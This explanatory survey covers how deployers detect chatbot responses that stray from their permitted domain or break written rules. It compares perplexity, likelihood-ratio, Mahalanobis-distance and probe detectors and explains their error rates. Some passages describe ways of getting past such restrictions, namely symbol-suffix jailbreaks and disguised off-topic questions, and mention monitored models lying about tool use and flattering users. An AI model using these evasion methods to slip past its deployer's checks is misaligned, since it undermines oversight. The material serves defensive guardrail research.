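# Detecting out-of-domain and off-policy responses from language models: methods and error rates

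## What counts as an out-of-domain or off-policy response, and how is a detector scored?

Developers train large language models on very broad collections of writing, so one model can discuss medicine, write software and explain tax law. But an organisation such as a hospital, shop or government department often deploys a model in a chat window for one purpose, with written rules about what it may and may not do there. The organisation then needs a way to detect responses that stray from that purpose or break a rule.

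Take a health service that offers citizens a chatbot for simple health questions, an example from Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. In their illustration the chatbot declines to help with tax fraud, until the user appends a string of stray symbols and gets a five-point plan. That plan is *out-of-domain*: its subject lies outside what the deployer means the system to handle. Honest advice on filling in a tax return would be out-of-domain too, since harm plays no part in the definition. Now suppose the chatbot's instructions forbid diagnosis, and it tells a patient what illness she has. The subject is health, as intended, but the response is *off-policy*, because it breaks a written rule about content or behaviour. (In reinforcement learning "off-policy" has an unrelated meaning: learning from actions that some other decision rule chose.)

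Commercial chatbots do stray in this way. According to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, a user got a shopping chatbot on Gap.com to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and the chatbot's supplier apologised to Gap. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported that Chipotle's agent answered coding questions, with little consequence beyond jokes. Emde and colleagues add that the deployer pays for computing that strangers use for their own ends, and that it may have a legal duty to validate the system, which is impossible while the system will talk about anything.

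### Distribution, domain and policy

Research papers often don't distinguish between text that is unlike the training data, text outside the intended subject, and text that breaks a rule, though a response can easily fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Many of the detection methods come from work on *out-of-distribution* text, meaning text from a different source than the training examples. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found little agreement on what the term covers and proposed dividing it into two kinds of shift. In a *background shift*, the setting or style changes but the features that matter for the task do not, as when a system trained on film reviews is given book reviews, where "movie" becomes "book" but the words of praise are much the same. In a *semantic shift*, the input is of a new kind, as when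 a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A patient's message describing a rash in dialect and capital letters is a background shift but still in-domain, so a detector that flags it makes an error even though the message does differ in distribution from the training examples.

The training data of general-purpose models already include tax law, so a tax question is not new to the model behind the health chatbot. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) remark in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that training on such broad web data blurs the boundary between in-domain and out-of-domain text. The useful reference is therefore a sample of text that the deployer permits, regardless of what was in the model's training data.

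Domain, by contrast, depends on what the deployer intends. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, call a user's message off-topic if it is irrelevant to the scope set in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. They concede that this definition is meaningless when the instructions amount to "chat about anything". Emde and colleagues instead define a set of forbidden responses that covers only part of what lies outside the domain. It excludes gibberish, which is off-topic but poses no risk.

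*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a set of one or more rules that an agent must follow. The rules need not concern the subject of a response. One of the paper's examples limits every response to three sentences, so a relevant answer of four sentences is off-policy. The paper also cites the Air Canada case, in which the airline was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. An airline's chatbot should discuss refunds, and a safety filter built around violence or hate speech has no category for the mistake. Chipotle's coding answers, by contrast, were plainly out-of-domain but would not break a policy that only banned, say, unauthorised refunds and the release of personal data.

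Out-of-domain and off-policy responses become the same category when a deployer writes the scope down as a rule. In *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), "policies" are constraints that separate permitted from forbidden subjects, and most of what the benchmark tests is what others would call domain restriction. Anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check what the researchers labelled, because papers use these terms differently.

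Rules can also require content. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the response to each test request must include and what it must avoid, and counts an error if the response fails on either. If a company permits product descriptions but prohibits personal medical advice, a diabetic customer who asks about lunch products should get the general description without the advice. A flat refusal and a personal diet plan would both break the policy. A detector that checks only for forbidden content will miss responses that leave out a required part. In the study, 47.6% of 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one policy.

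Detection gets harder as the unwanted text gets closer to the permitted text. *Far* out-of-domain text differs in both subject and style, like a request for Python code sent to the health chatbot. *Near* out-of-domain text looks similar and differs only in finer points of meaning, like a question about a dog's medication. A good result on far text is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on near text. For their far tests, Shaheen and Mendelson used posts from internet discussion groups as the domain and film reviews, among other things, as the outside text. For one of their near tests, they split a single news collection by topic. With business news as the domain, their detector accepted a story labeled "Sci/Tech" about the quarterly loss of the computer maker Gateway, though the label may have been wrong rather than the detector.

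### Checking the request or checking the response

A deployer can check the user's request before the model generates anything, or the model's response before the user sees it. The British government's GOV.UK Chat, which uses published government guidance to answer questions, does both. A pattern search rejects any question containing a phone number, email address or card number, according to the science ministry's official record of the system (DSIT, *GOV.UK Chat*). A router then sorts questions by intent, so that a greeting or a request for personal advice gets its own kind of reply (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Another call to a language model compares the draft answer with a numbered list of rules. This check returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules that the answer triggered, according to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*.

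The team added the response check later. According to its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), it did so because deliberate attacks by testers had exposed problem answers that the team did not believe better instructions could prevent.

Checking the request saves computation because it can stop the process before the model generates a response. But it only predicts what the model will do. The model may politely refuse an off-topic request, which is an acceptable response, or make an unauthorised promise in reply to an ordinary question about refunds. Users can also disguise requests. Lei and colleagues had a language model rewrite off-topic exam questions to look relevant to the chatbot's business while still asking for the same thing. Qwen-3 (235B), a large open model, refused 99.3% of the plain English questions but only 28.7% of the disguised ones.

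Checking the response tests what the model actually produced, but a checker that sees only the response can fail because the same answer may be in-domain for one request and out-of-domain for another. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is in-domain if the user asked "How often is a tax report due?" but out-of-domain if the user asked "How often should I shower?" A checker that reads the request and response together avoids this problem, but it is then exposed to an attacker's wording in the request.

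Much of the published evidence concerns requests rather than responses. Chua and colleagues score incoming text, as do Shaheen and Mendelson. Lei and colleagues use no separate detector and record whether the chatbot itself refuses. None of the figures from these studies is an error rate for judging responses.

### From text to a score

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of one in ten billion. Long texts therefore have low probabilities whatever their subject, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

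To compute these probabilities, the model represents the text at each of its layers as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. An *embedding* is also a list of numbers that represents a text, usually produced by a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. GOV.UK Chat uses embeddings to find the guidance nearest to a question. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of texts, such as health answers. A *classifier* is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories, normally with a probability for its choice.

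A *detector* turns any of these quantities into a single score and flags the text if the score passes a *threshold*. The score may measure something other than what the deployer wants to know. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty shows only that it cannot separate the labels it was trained on. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence. Their experiments use images, but the argument also applies to text. A classifier that sorts patients' messages into appointments and payments could well file a tax question under payments with high confidence.

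### Counting the errors

A useful score has to report errors on legitimate requests separately from errors on prohibited ones, because a single accuracy figure hides the difference between them. *COMPASS* (2026), which tested seven models against company lists of permitted and prohibited content, found that they handled over 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of the prohibited requests designed to evade refusal.

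The convention throughout is that unacceptable text, whether out-of-domain or off-policy, is the *positive* class, and that a higher score means a more suspect text. Suppose a detector reads 1,100 responses, of which 100 are unacceptable:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable texts that the detector flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of unacceptable texts that it misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. *Recall* is one minus the FNR, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 140, or 64%. Unlike the other three, precision changes with the proportion of unacceptable texts in the traffic, even if the detector stays the same.

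Two common measures combine these into one number. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.75 here. *Youden's J* is recall minus FPR, which is 0.85 here. J is 0 for a detector that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. Emde and colleagues used J to pick a threshold for separating medical answers from answers on other topics. At the best setting, the method caught 99% of the outside answers and wrongly rejected 1% of the medical ones, a J of 0.98. The answers came from existing datasets, not from a chatbot in use.

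All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering it catches more unacceptable text but also flags more acceptable text. *AUROC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It equals the probability that a random unacceptable text scores higher than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *FPR@95* is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unacceptable texts.

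Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in usefulness. For example, detector A might score 80% of the unacceptable texts above every acceptable one but be unable to tell the other 20% from acceptable text. Detector B might score 80% of the acceptable texts below every unacceptable one but scatter the other 20% evenly among the unacceptable texts. Each detector correctly orders 80% of the pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable text, and gets half of the remaining 20% right by chance, so both have an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

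| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 80% | 5% |
| FPR@95 | 75% | 19% |

A shop that cannot risk turning away customers would want A and would find B nearly useless. B would suit a deployer that must catch almost everything and can have staff review a fifth of its legitimate traffic.

Real detectors show milder versions of this. On ROSTD, a near out-of-domain collection of requests, Shaheen and Mendelson report an AUROC of 0.953 and an FPR@95 of 17.6% for one detector, and 0.955 and 26.0% for another. The second detector ranks requests slightly better but raises about 50% more false alarms. In a far out-of-domain test with film reviews as the outside text, a detector with an AUROC of 0.917 had an FPR@95 of 62%. A detector can also have a high AUROC and a badly placed threshold. Chua and colleagues tested two simple methods that compare embeddings,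 with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90, but at the thresholds used, they caught 42% and 63% of off-topic requests.

Metric names and score signs vary between papers. Emde and colleagues write "false rejection rate" for FPR, and Arora and colleagues write "false alarm rate at 95% recall" for FPR@95. Arora and colleagues also flag a text when its score falls below the threshold, but reversing the sign of the score makes the two conventions equivalent. Changing which class counts as positive, however, changes the reported figures. If a paper counts acceptable text as positive, its FPR@95 is the share of unacceptable texts that pass when 95% of acceptable ones do, and the last row of the table above would read 19% for A and 75% for B.

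No formula can determine which error is worse. Youden's J gives equal weight to a one-point rise in either error rate, but deployers seldom do. When the GOV.UK Chat team added its response check in 2024, it focused on false positives because they would restrict what users could do with the service. The team accepted that some inappropriate answers would get through because the pilot was closed to the public.

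## Can a language model's own probabilities show that text is out of domain?

A language model computes a probability for every token it reads or writes, so a detector that uses these probabilities takes little compute to run. On their own, the probabilities are a poor guide to whether a text is in the permitted domain. They work much better when compared with the probabilities a second model gives the same text.

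### Perplexity

The usual way to sum up a model's token probabilities is *perplexity*. For a text x of N tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The formula for perplexity averages the tokens' log-probabilities, reverses the sign and exponentiates the result. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing each token from ten equally likely candidates. If the model predicts every token with certainty, the perplexity is 1. A health service could fine-tune a model on permitted answers and flag any response whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. This assumes that the fine-tuned model predicts health answers well and everything else badly.

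Some evidence supports treating high perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found a high correlation between the perplexity that the open model OLMo gave to statements and counts of the same word sequences in its training data. But common word sequences occur in text on every subject, including subjects outside the permitted domain, so low perplexity doesn't show that text is in domain.

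### Softmax and energy scores

Two other scores come from classifiers. A classifier that sorts patients' messages into categories first computes a raw number for each category, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one. The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these:

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging inputs for which a classifier's highest class probability is low, since a classifier tends to be less confident about inputs unlike its training data. A classifier trained on film reviews separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. The method did worse when the outside text was more similar to the training text. A classifier trained on 15 of the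 20 subjects in a collection of internet discussion posts separated posts on those subjects from posts on the other five with an AUROC of only 0.75.

Softmax probabilities only rank the known categories against each other, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so the score has the weakness Li and colleagues describe. Suppose a message about an appointment gets logits of 9 for "appointments" and 3 for "payments", while a tax question gets −1 and 5. The gap is six in both cases, so both messages get a maximum softmax probability of 0.998.

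The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax throws away. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energy is close to the largest logit with its sign reversed, so it is about −9 for the appointment and −5 for the tax question. A higher energy means a more suspect input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, showed that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs and raise their largest logit, so adding the two cancels much of the signal. In one of their examples, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, using energy instead of softmax reduced the share of outside images wrongly accepted from 51%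 to 33% across six sets.

The improvement has not carried over reliably to text. Li and colleagues tested softmax, energy and two related scores on BART, a language model they trained to classify pairs of sentences. All four scores failed to flag most of the out-of-domain text.

Both scores also need categories, which a chatbot that writes free text doesn't have. At each position it applies a softmax over the possible next tokens, but a high maximum there shows only that the next token is easy to guess. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore treated perplexity as the natural counterpart of the softmax score for text-generating models, and tested how well it worked, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*.

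### When the wrong subject is easier to predict

"Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models" tested perplexity with PEGASUS, a summarisation model, fine-tuned on BBC news articles and their summaries. The paper measured the perplexity of the summaries the model wrote for texts from other sources. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles, giving an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than chance. Perplexity did better on texts less similar to BBC news, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91 for forum posts and chat dialogues, but even there the scores overlapped heavily with those of BBC summaries. The paper concluded that perplexity was ill-suited to the task and turned to the model's hidden states, as has much later work.

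Perplexity fails to reliably identify out-of-domain text because it depends both on how far a text is from the training examples and on how predictable the text is in any setting. Ren and colleagues noticed that their model often summarised CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted", which is a useless summary but easy to predict because it is a stock sentence. A bland off-topic chatbot response can likewise have a lower perplexity than a good medical answer full of drug names and doses.

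*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the summarisation test and got nearly the same result for CNN and the Daily Mail, an AUROC of 0.417. A threshold that accepted 95% of the in-domain summaries also accepted an average of 63% of the out-of-domain ones across four sources.

In English-to-French translation, however, perplexity was competitive with methods based on hidden states. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this is because a source sentence has few good translations, while an article has many equally good summaries. When many wordings are acceptable, the model assigns each one a low probability even if the subject is familiar.

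That explanation is plausible but does not fit the earlier results. Ren and colleagues had also tested translation, with a similar model trained on the same collection, and perplexity did badly:

| AUROC of perplexity | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing texts | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.731 |

The task is the same in both columns, so it can't account for the difference. One group trained its model for two million steps and the other for 100,000, which may be part of the reason. Whatever the cause, a deployer cannot assume that a perplexity detector will still work after someone retrains the model, or even that higher perplexity will still indicate out-of-domain text.

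Averaging perplexity over a whole text can also hide a few unusual tokens. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fine-tuned models from the open Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families on harmless conversations. To find kinds of misbehaviour missing from the training data, they measured the perplexity of new conversations, scoring requests and responses together. Perplexity helped detect extreme flattery, where many of the words are unusual, but not a chatbot's lies about using a software tool. In one conversation, the user asked for a pizza and the chatbot called a mortgage calculator. Very few of the tokens had high perplexity, and they had little effect on the conversation's average.

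Feng and colleagues added perplexity to the score of a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a conversation is safe. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless conversations like those in training. With the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, adding perplexity raised average recall from 38.8% to 43.1%. Across the six models they tried, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 percentage points.

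The combined detector also raised false alarms on harmless text in an unfamiliar style. It flagged 10.9% of acceptable conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none.

### Cancelling out general predictability

The remedy is to ask whether a text is more predictable to a model of the permitted domain than to a model of language in general. Suppose that permitted texts come from a distribution p_in and unwanted texts from another, p_out. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic theorem of statistics, the best possible score is the *likelihood ratio*

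S(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

No other score catches more unwanted text at the same false positive rate. But nobody knows p_out, because a deployer cannot list everything that users might get a chatbot to say.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, point out that a detector based on low probability alone makes a hidden assumption about p_out. It amounts to setting the top of the fraction to a constant, as though unwanted text were equally likely to be any string of characters. But real off-topic answers are fluent prose. A general-purpose language model is a better stand-in for p_out, since it has learned what fluent prose on all subjects looks like. Their score is therefore

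S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

where the base model is the original and the tuned model is the same one after fine-tuning on in-domain text.

Let g(x) be the amount by which fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a text x, so that log p_tuned(x) = log p_base(x) + g(x). Then log S(x) = −g(x). Grammar, stock phrases and common words make a text more probable under both models, so their effects cancel, leaving only the effect of the in-domain training.

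For example, suppose a stock sentence from a tax form has a probability of 0.5 per token under both the base and tuned models. Its perplexity under the tuned model is 2, and its per-token ratio of base to tuned probability is 1. Suppose an instruction about insulin doses has a probability of 0.02 per token under the base model and 0.1 under the tuned one. Its perplexity under the tuned model is 10, so a perplexity detector would wrongly rank it as more suspect than the tax sentence. Its ratio is only 0.2, so a detector based on the ratio would correctly rank the tax sentence as more suspect.

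Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio with raw likelihood, the plain probability of the whole text. These are their AUROCs for the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

| In-domain text | Outside text | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion posts (20 Newsgroups) | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Discussion posts (20 Newsgroups) | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
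| Requests to an assistant (ROSTD) | Requests it does not support | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Voice commands (SNIPS) | Commands about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests of 150 kinds (CLINC150) | Requests of other kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages (SMS) | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 in the first row is mostly due to length. The discussion posts are much longer than the film-review sentences, so raw likelihood ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, would avoid that mistake.

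The near out-of-domain tests, on ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150, are more informative. The ratio beat raw likelihood in all three, but its FPR@95 on CLINC150 was 38.4%. The table covers only existing texts and users' requests, not chatbot responses.

Text-message spam is the exception, and Zhang and colleagues explain it convincingly. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and the base model predicts misspelled text no better than the tuned one does. The ratio relies on unwanted text being natural language, which this spam is not. When the researchers fine-tuned the second model on spam, which gave them a much better estimate of p_out, the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 1.000.

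Zhang and colleagues note that a 2022 study had already tried the same ratio with GPT-2, a much smaller model, and found it inferior to another method. They credit their better results to using larger models. But their own figures show no further gain from size. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did about as well as the smaller one on most tests and worse on text-message spam, where it scored 0.810. They tested only Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both released in 2023, so their results don't show how the ratio would perform with the much stronger models of 2026.

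### Scoring the answer to detect the question

Short questions contain little text for a detector to score, so Zhang and colleagues tried scoring a specialised model's answers to them. They used versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. The in-domain questions came from test sets in those fields, and the out-of-domain questions came from general collections such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A specialised model's answer might well be odd enough to show that a question is out of domain. For example, when asked "Are there nuclear power plants in the US?", the mathematics model calculated that 30 of 50 states is 60%, multiplied 60% by 50, and answered 30.

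They computed the ratio in four ways: for the question q alone, for the answer a alone, for the two together, and for the answer given the question, which is p_base(a|q) / p_tuned(a|q). With BoolQ as the outside text, the AUROCs for the seven-billion-parameter models were:

| In-domain questions | Question | Answer | Both together | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
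| Law (CaseHOLD) | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

In Zhang and colleagues' full results, the ratio for the answer alone has the highest AUROC in only three of 18 comparisons, all with the legal model, and its AUROC falls to 0.496 in one of the mathematics tests. These results do not support their conclusion that this ratio is consistently the best and has an AUROC above 0.5 in every case. A different ratio works best in each field, and the best one in mathematics is the worst in law. A deployer would therefore need labelled examples of out-of-domain questions to choose a ratio, although one of the method's supposed advantages was that it did not need them.

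An AUROC of 0.13 means that the score separates the two groups fairly well but in the wrong direction, which suggests that something other than subject causes this separation. Length is a likely cause. Because the tuned model wrote the answer, it gives that answer a higher probability, on average, than the base model does. The logarithm of the ratio therefore tends to fall with every extra token, so long answers look more in-domain than short ones regardless of subject. The formula Zhang and colleagues use does not correct for length.

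### Why the ratio must be divided by length

Emde and colleagues do correct for it. They compare the deployed model, L, with a *guide model*, G, a small model trained only on in-domain text. For a request x and response y, their score is based on log( L(y|x) / G(y) ). The guide model never sees the request, so an attacker's wording cannot influence G(y).

They illustrate the problem with two imaginary responses. The deployed model gives every token a probability of 0.1 in both cases, as one would expect for text that it wrote itself. The guide model gives each token 0.05 if the response is in-domain and 0.01 if it is out-of-domain. The ratio per token is then 2 for the in-domain response and 10 for the other. Over a whole response these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up (here to base 2):

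| | 1 token | 10 tokens | Per token, at any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain (0.1 against 0.05) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Out-of-domain (0.1 against 0.01) | 3.3 | 33.2 | 3.3 |

No fixed threshold on the total works at every length. A threshold of 3 catches the out-of-domain response at any length but also flags every in-domain response of more than three tokens. A threshold of 10 accepts the in-domain response of ten tokens but also accepts out-of-domain responses of up to three tokens. Dividing the logarithm by the number of tokens solves this, because any threshold between 1.0 and 3.3 then separates the two at every length. Emde and colleagues do the equivalent by rejecting a response if its total exceeds k times its length, where k is a constant the deployer chooses. They use this rule to derive an upper limit on the probability that the system gives a particular out-of-domain response.

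Dividing by length brings back the dilution that Feng and colleagues saw with perplexity. If a 200-token response contains 190 tokens of proper health advice and a ten-token sentence of tax advice, with the same per-token values as in the table, the average is (190 × 1.0 + 10 × 3.3) / 200, or about 1.1, well below a threshold of 2. Scoring each sentence separately would catch the tax advice, but sentence scores vary more by chance because they are based on fewer tokens.

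### What each score requires

| Score | Output needed from the model | Models | In-domain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of each token | One | A sample to set the threshold, and usually text for fine-tuning |
| Maximum softmax probability | Probability of each category | One classifier | Examples labelled by category |
| Energy | Logits for each category | One classifier | Examples labelled by category |
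| Likelihood ratio | Probability of each token, from both models | Two | Text to train the in-domain model, and a sample to set the threshold |

If a service returns only text, the deployer cannot see the model's token probabilities. It can still score the response with an open model, since the model that scores a text need not be the one that wrote it. Feng and colleagues scored their conversations this way. But the ratio that Emde and colleagues use requires the deployed model's own probabilities.

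An organisation that has fine-tuned an open model already has both models needed for the ratio that Zhang and colleagues propose. An organisation that steers a general model with written instructions alone must train a second model, but that model can be small. Emde and colleagues used a guide model of 33.7 million parameters to check a model with about two billion in one experiment, where the permitted domain was Shakespeare's plays.

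## Can distances or probes in a model's representations separate the two?

Ren and colleagues used the model's hidden states after perplexity failed to tell CNN summaries from BBC ones. Texts on similar subjects tend to have similar hidden states, so a detector can flag a text whose hidden state is far from those of permitted texts. A developer can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, on examples of permitted and unwanted text. Distances work well when the unwanted text is very different from the permitted text, but often fail when the two are similar. Probes can do much better on these close cases, as long as the unwanted text resembles the unwanted examples they were trained on.

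### Measuring the distance from permitted text

A language model computes a hidden state for every token, but a detector needs one list of numbers for the whole text. Ren and colleagues average the hidden states of all tokens. Other researchers use the last token's hidden state, which also depends on all the earlier tokens.

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two such lists, a and b:

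cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. Suppose permitted health answers average (4, 3). A text at (8, 6) lies in the same direction, so its similarity to that average is 1 even though it is twice as far from the origin. A text at (−3, 4) lies at a right angle to the average, so its similarity is 0. The detector flags texts whose similarity to the permitted average is too low.

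A *nearest-neighbour* detector stores the representations of many permitted texts and measures how far a new text is from the k-th closest of them. If k is 1, a single tax answer stored by mistake among the health answers will make other tax answers look permitted. A larger k, such as 5, prevents this.

*Mahalanobis distance* allows for the fact that permitted texts vary more in some directions than in others. The detector first computes the average μ of the permitted representations. It then computes their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new text x is

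MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose each text has only two numbers, which vary independently around an average of (0, 0), with a variance of 9 for the first number and 1 for the second. The formula then reduces to x₁²/9 + x₂²/1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both three units from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 9/9 = 1 and 9/1 = 9. Permitted texts often differ from the average by three units in the first number and very rarely do so in the second, so only (0, 3) is suspect. (Some papers take the square root, which gives 1 and 3 and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

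Real hidden states are much larger. With 4,096 numbers per text, the covariance matrix has over eight million distinct entries, which a deployer cannot estimate reliably from a few hundred permitted examples. The distance also adds up deviations in every direction, so if a permitted subject and a forbidden one differ in only a few directions, variation in the others can easily hide the difference.

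### Subtracting the distance from ordinary text

A text can also be far from the permitted average because it would be unusual in any setting, which is the problem that perplexity had. The remedy is similar too. Ren and colleagues compute a second Mahalanobis distance, to the average of a broad collection of web text, and subtract it:

RMD(x) = MD_in(x) − MD_background(x)

They call this the *relative Mahalanobis distance*. If the representations follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, then the Mahalanobis distance is minus twice the logarithm of a text's probability density, apart from a constant. Subtracting one distance from the other therefore amounts to taking a likelihood ratio between two Gaussian models of hidden states instead of two language models.

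In the two-number example, the points (9, 0) and (0, 3) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 9. Suppose web text has the same average but a variance of 9 in both numbers. The background distances are then 81/9 = 9 and 9/9 = 1, and subtracting these gives relative distances of 0 and 8. The relative distance is higher for (0, 3) because that point is unusual only for permitted text, while (9, 0) is unusual for any text.

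Ren and colleagues tested these scores on the summaries that their BBC-trained model generated, which makes this one of the few studies to judge model output:

| AUROC on generated summaries | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news publishers | Informal Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 |
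| Linear classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

The linear classifier in the last row learned to distinguish the hidden states of in-domain text from those of general web text, without any examples from the three outside sources. It did best in nearly every summarisation test.

These figures may overstate how well the methods detect off-topic responses. Ren and colleagues suggest that the scores work well on summaries because a model's bad summaries look very different from the human-written ones it learned from. A health chatbot's fluent, correct answer about tax would not look different in that way. When they scored the CNN and Daily Mail articles instead of the summaries, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.651 and that of relative distance to 0.828, though the linear classifier still reached 0.997.

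All three methods failed to detect legal text as out-of-domain in the translation experiment. Relative distance had an AUROC of 0.355 on the translations of legal sentences, and the linear classifier had 0.507. Ren and colleagues found that the legal sentences shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

### When permitted text forms several clusters

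Mahalanobis distance assumes that permitted texts form a single cluster around one average. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that this is false for text generators. In classification, researchers avoid the problem by measuring the distance to each category separately, but a text generator has no categories to measure from.

For example, suppose a health chatbot answers questions about appointments and medication. On some axis, the appointment answers cluster around −5 and the medication answers around +5, each with a variance of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A typical medication answer then has a Mahalanobis distance of 25/26, or about 0.96. An outside text at 0, between the clusters, has a distance of 0, so it looks more in-domain than any of the chatbot's answers. A nearest-neighbour detector would avoid this mistake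 because the outside text is far from every stored example.

Darrin and colleagues support their objection with a plot of hidden states from translation models, in which the in-domain sentences form several groups. The plot shows the input sentences rather than the translations, so it is indirect evidence about generated text.

Their error rates suggest that the assumption makes detection moderately worse. When a translation model trained on everyday sentences received medical or parliamentary text, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.78 and an FPR@95 of 59%. The best alternative, which compares the model's output probabilities with those for a reference set, had 0.86 and 50%. When a chatbot trained on customer-service conversations received other kinds of dialogue, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.84 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.86 for the better method. But even the better method flagged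 52% of the customer-service conversations when set to catch 95% of the other dialogues, so neither would be usable at that threshold.

### Learning a boundary instead

A *linear probe* uses examples of unwanted text as well as permitted text. For a text with hidden state z, its score is

s = σ(w · z + b)

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that unwanted examples score close to 1 and permitted ones close to 0. The function σ only converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe defines a flat boundary in the space of hidden states, and a text's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls on and how far away it is.

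A probe's advantage over a distance is that training can give large weights to the few directions that separate the two groups and small weights to the rest. But the boundary depends on which unwanted examples the developer collected. Suppose, in the two-number example, that all of them lie near (0, 3). The trained probe will flag texts whose second number is high. It will give an unwanted text at (0, −3) a very low score, even though that text's Mahalanobis distance is 9, the same as that of (0, 3).

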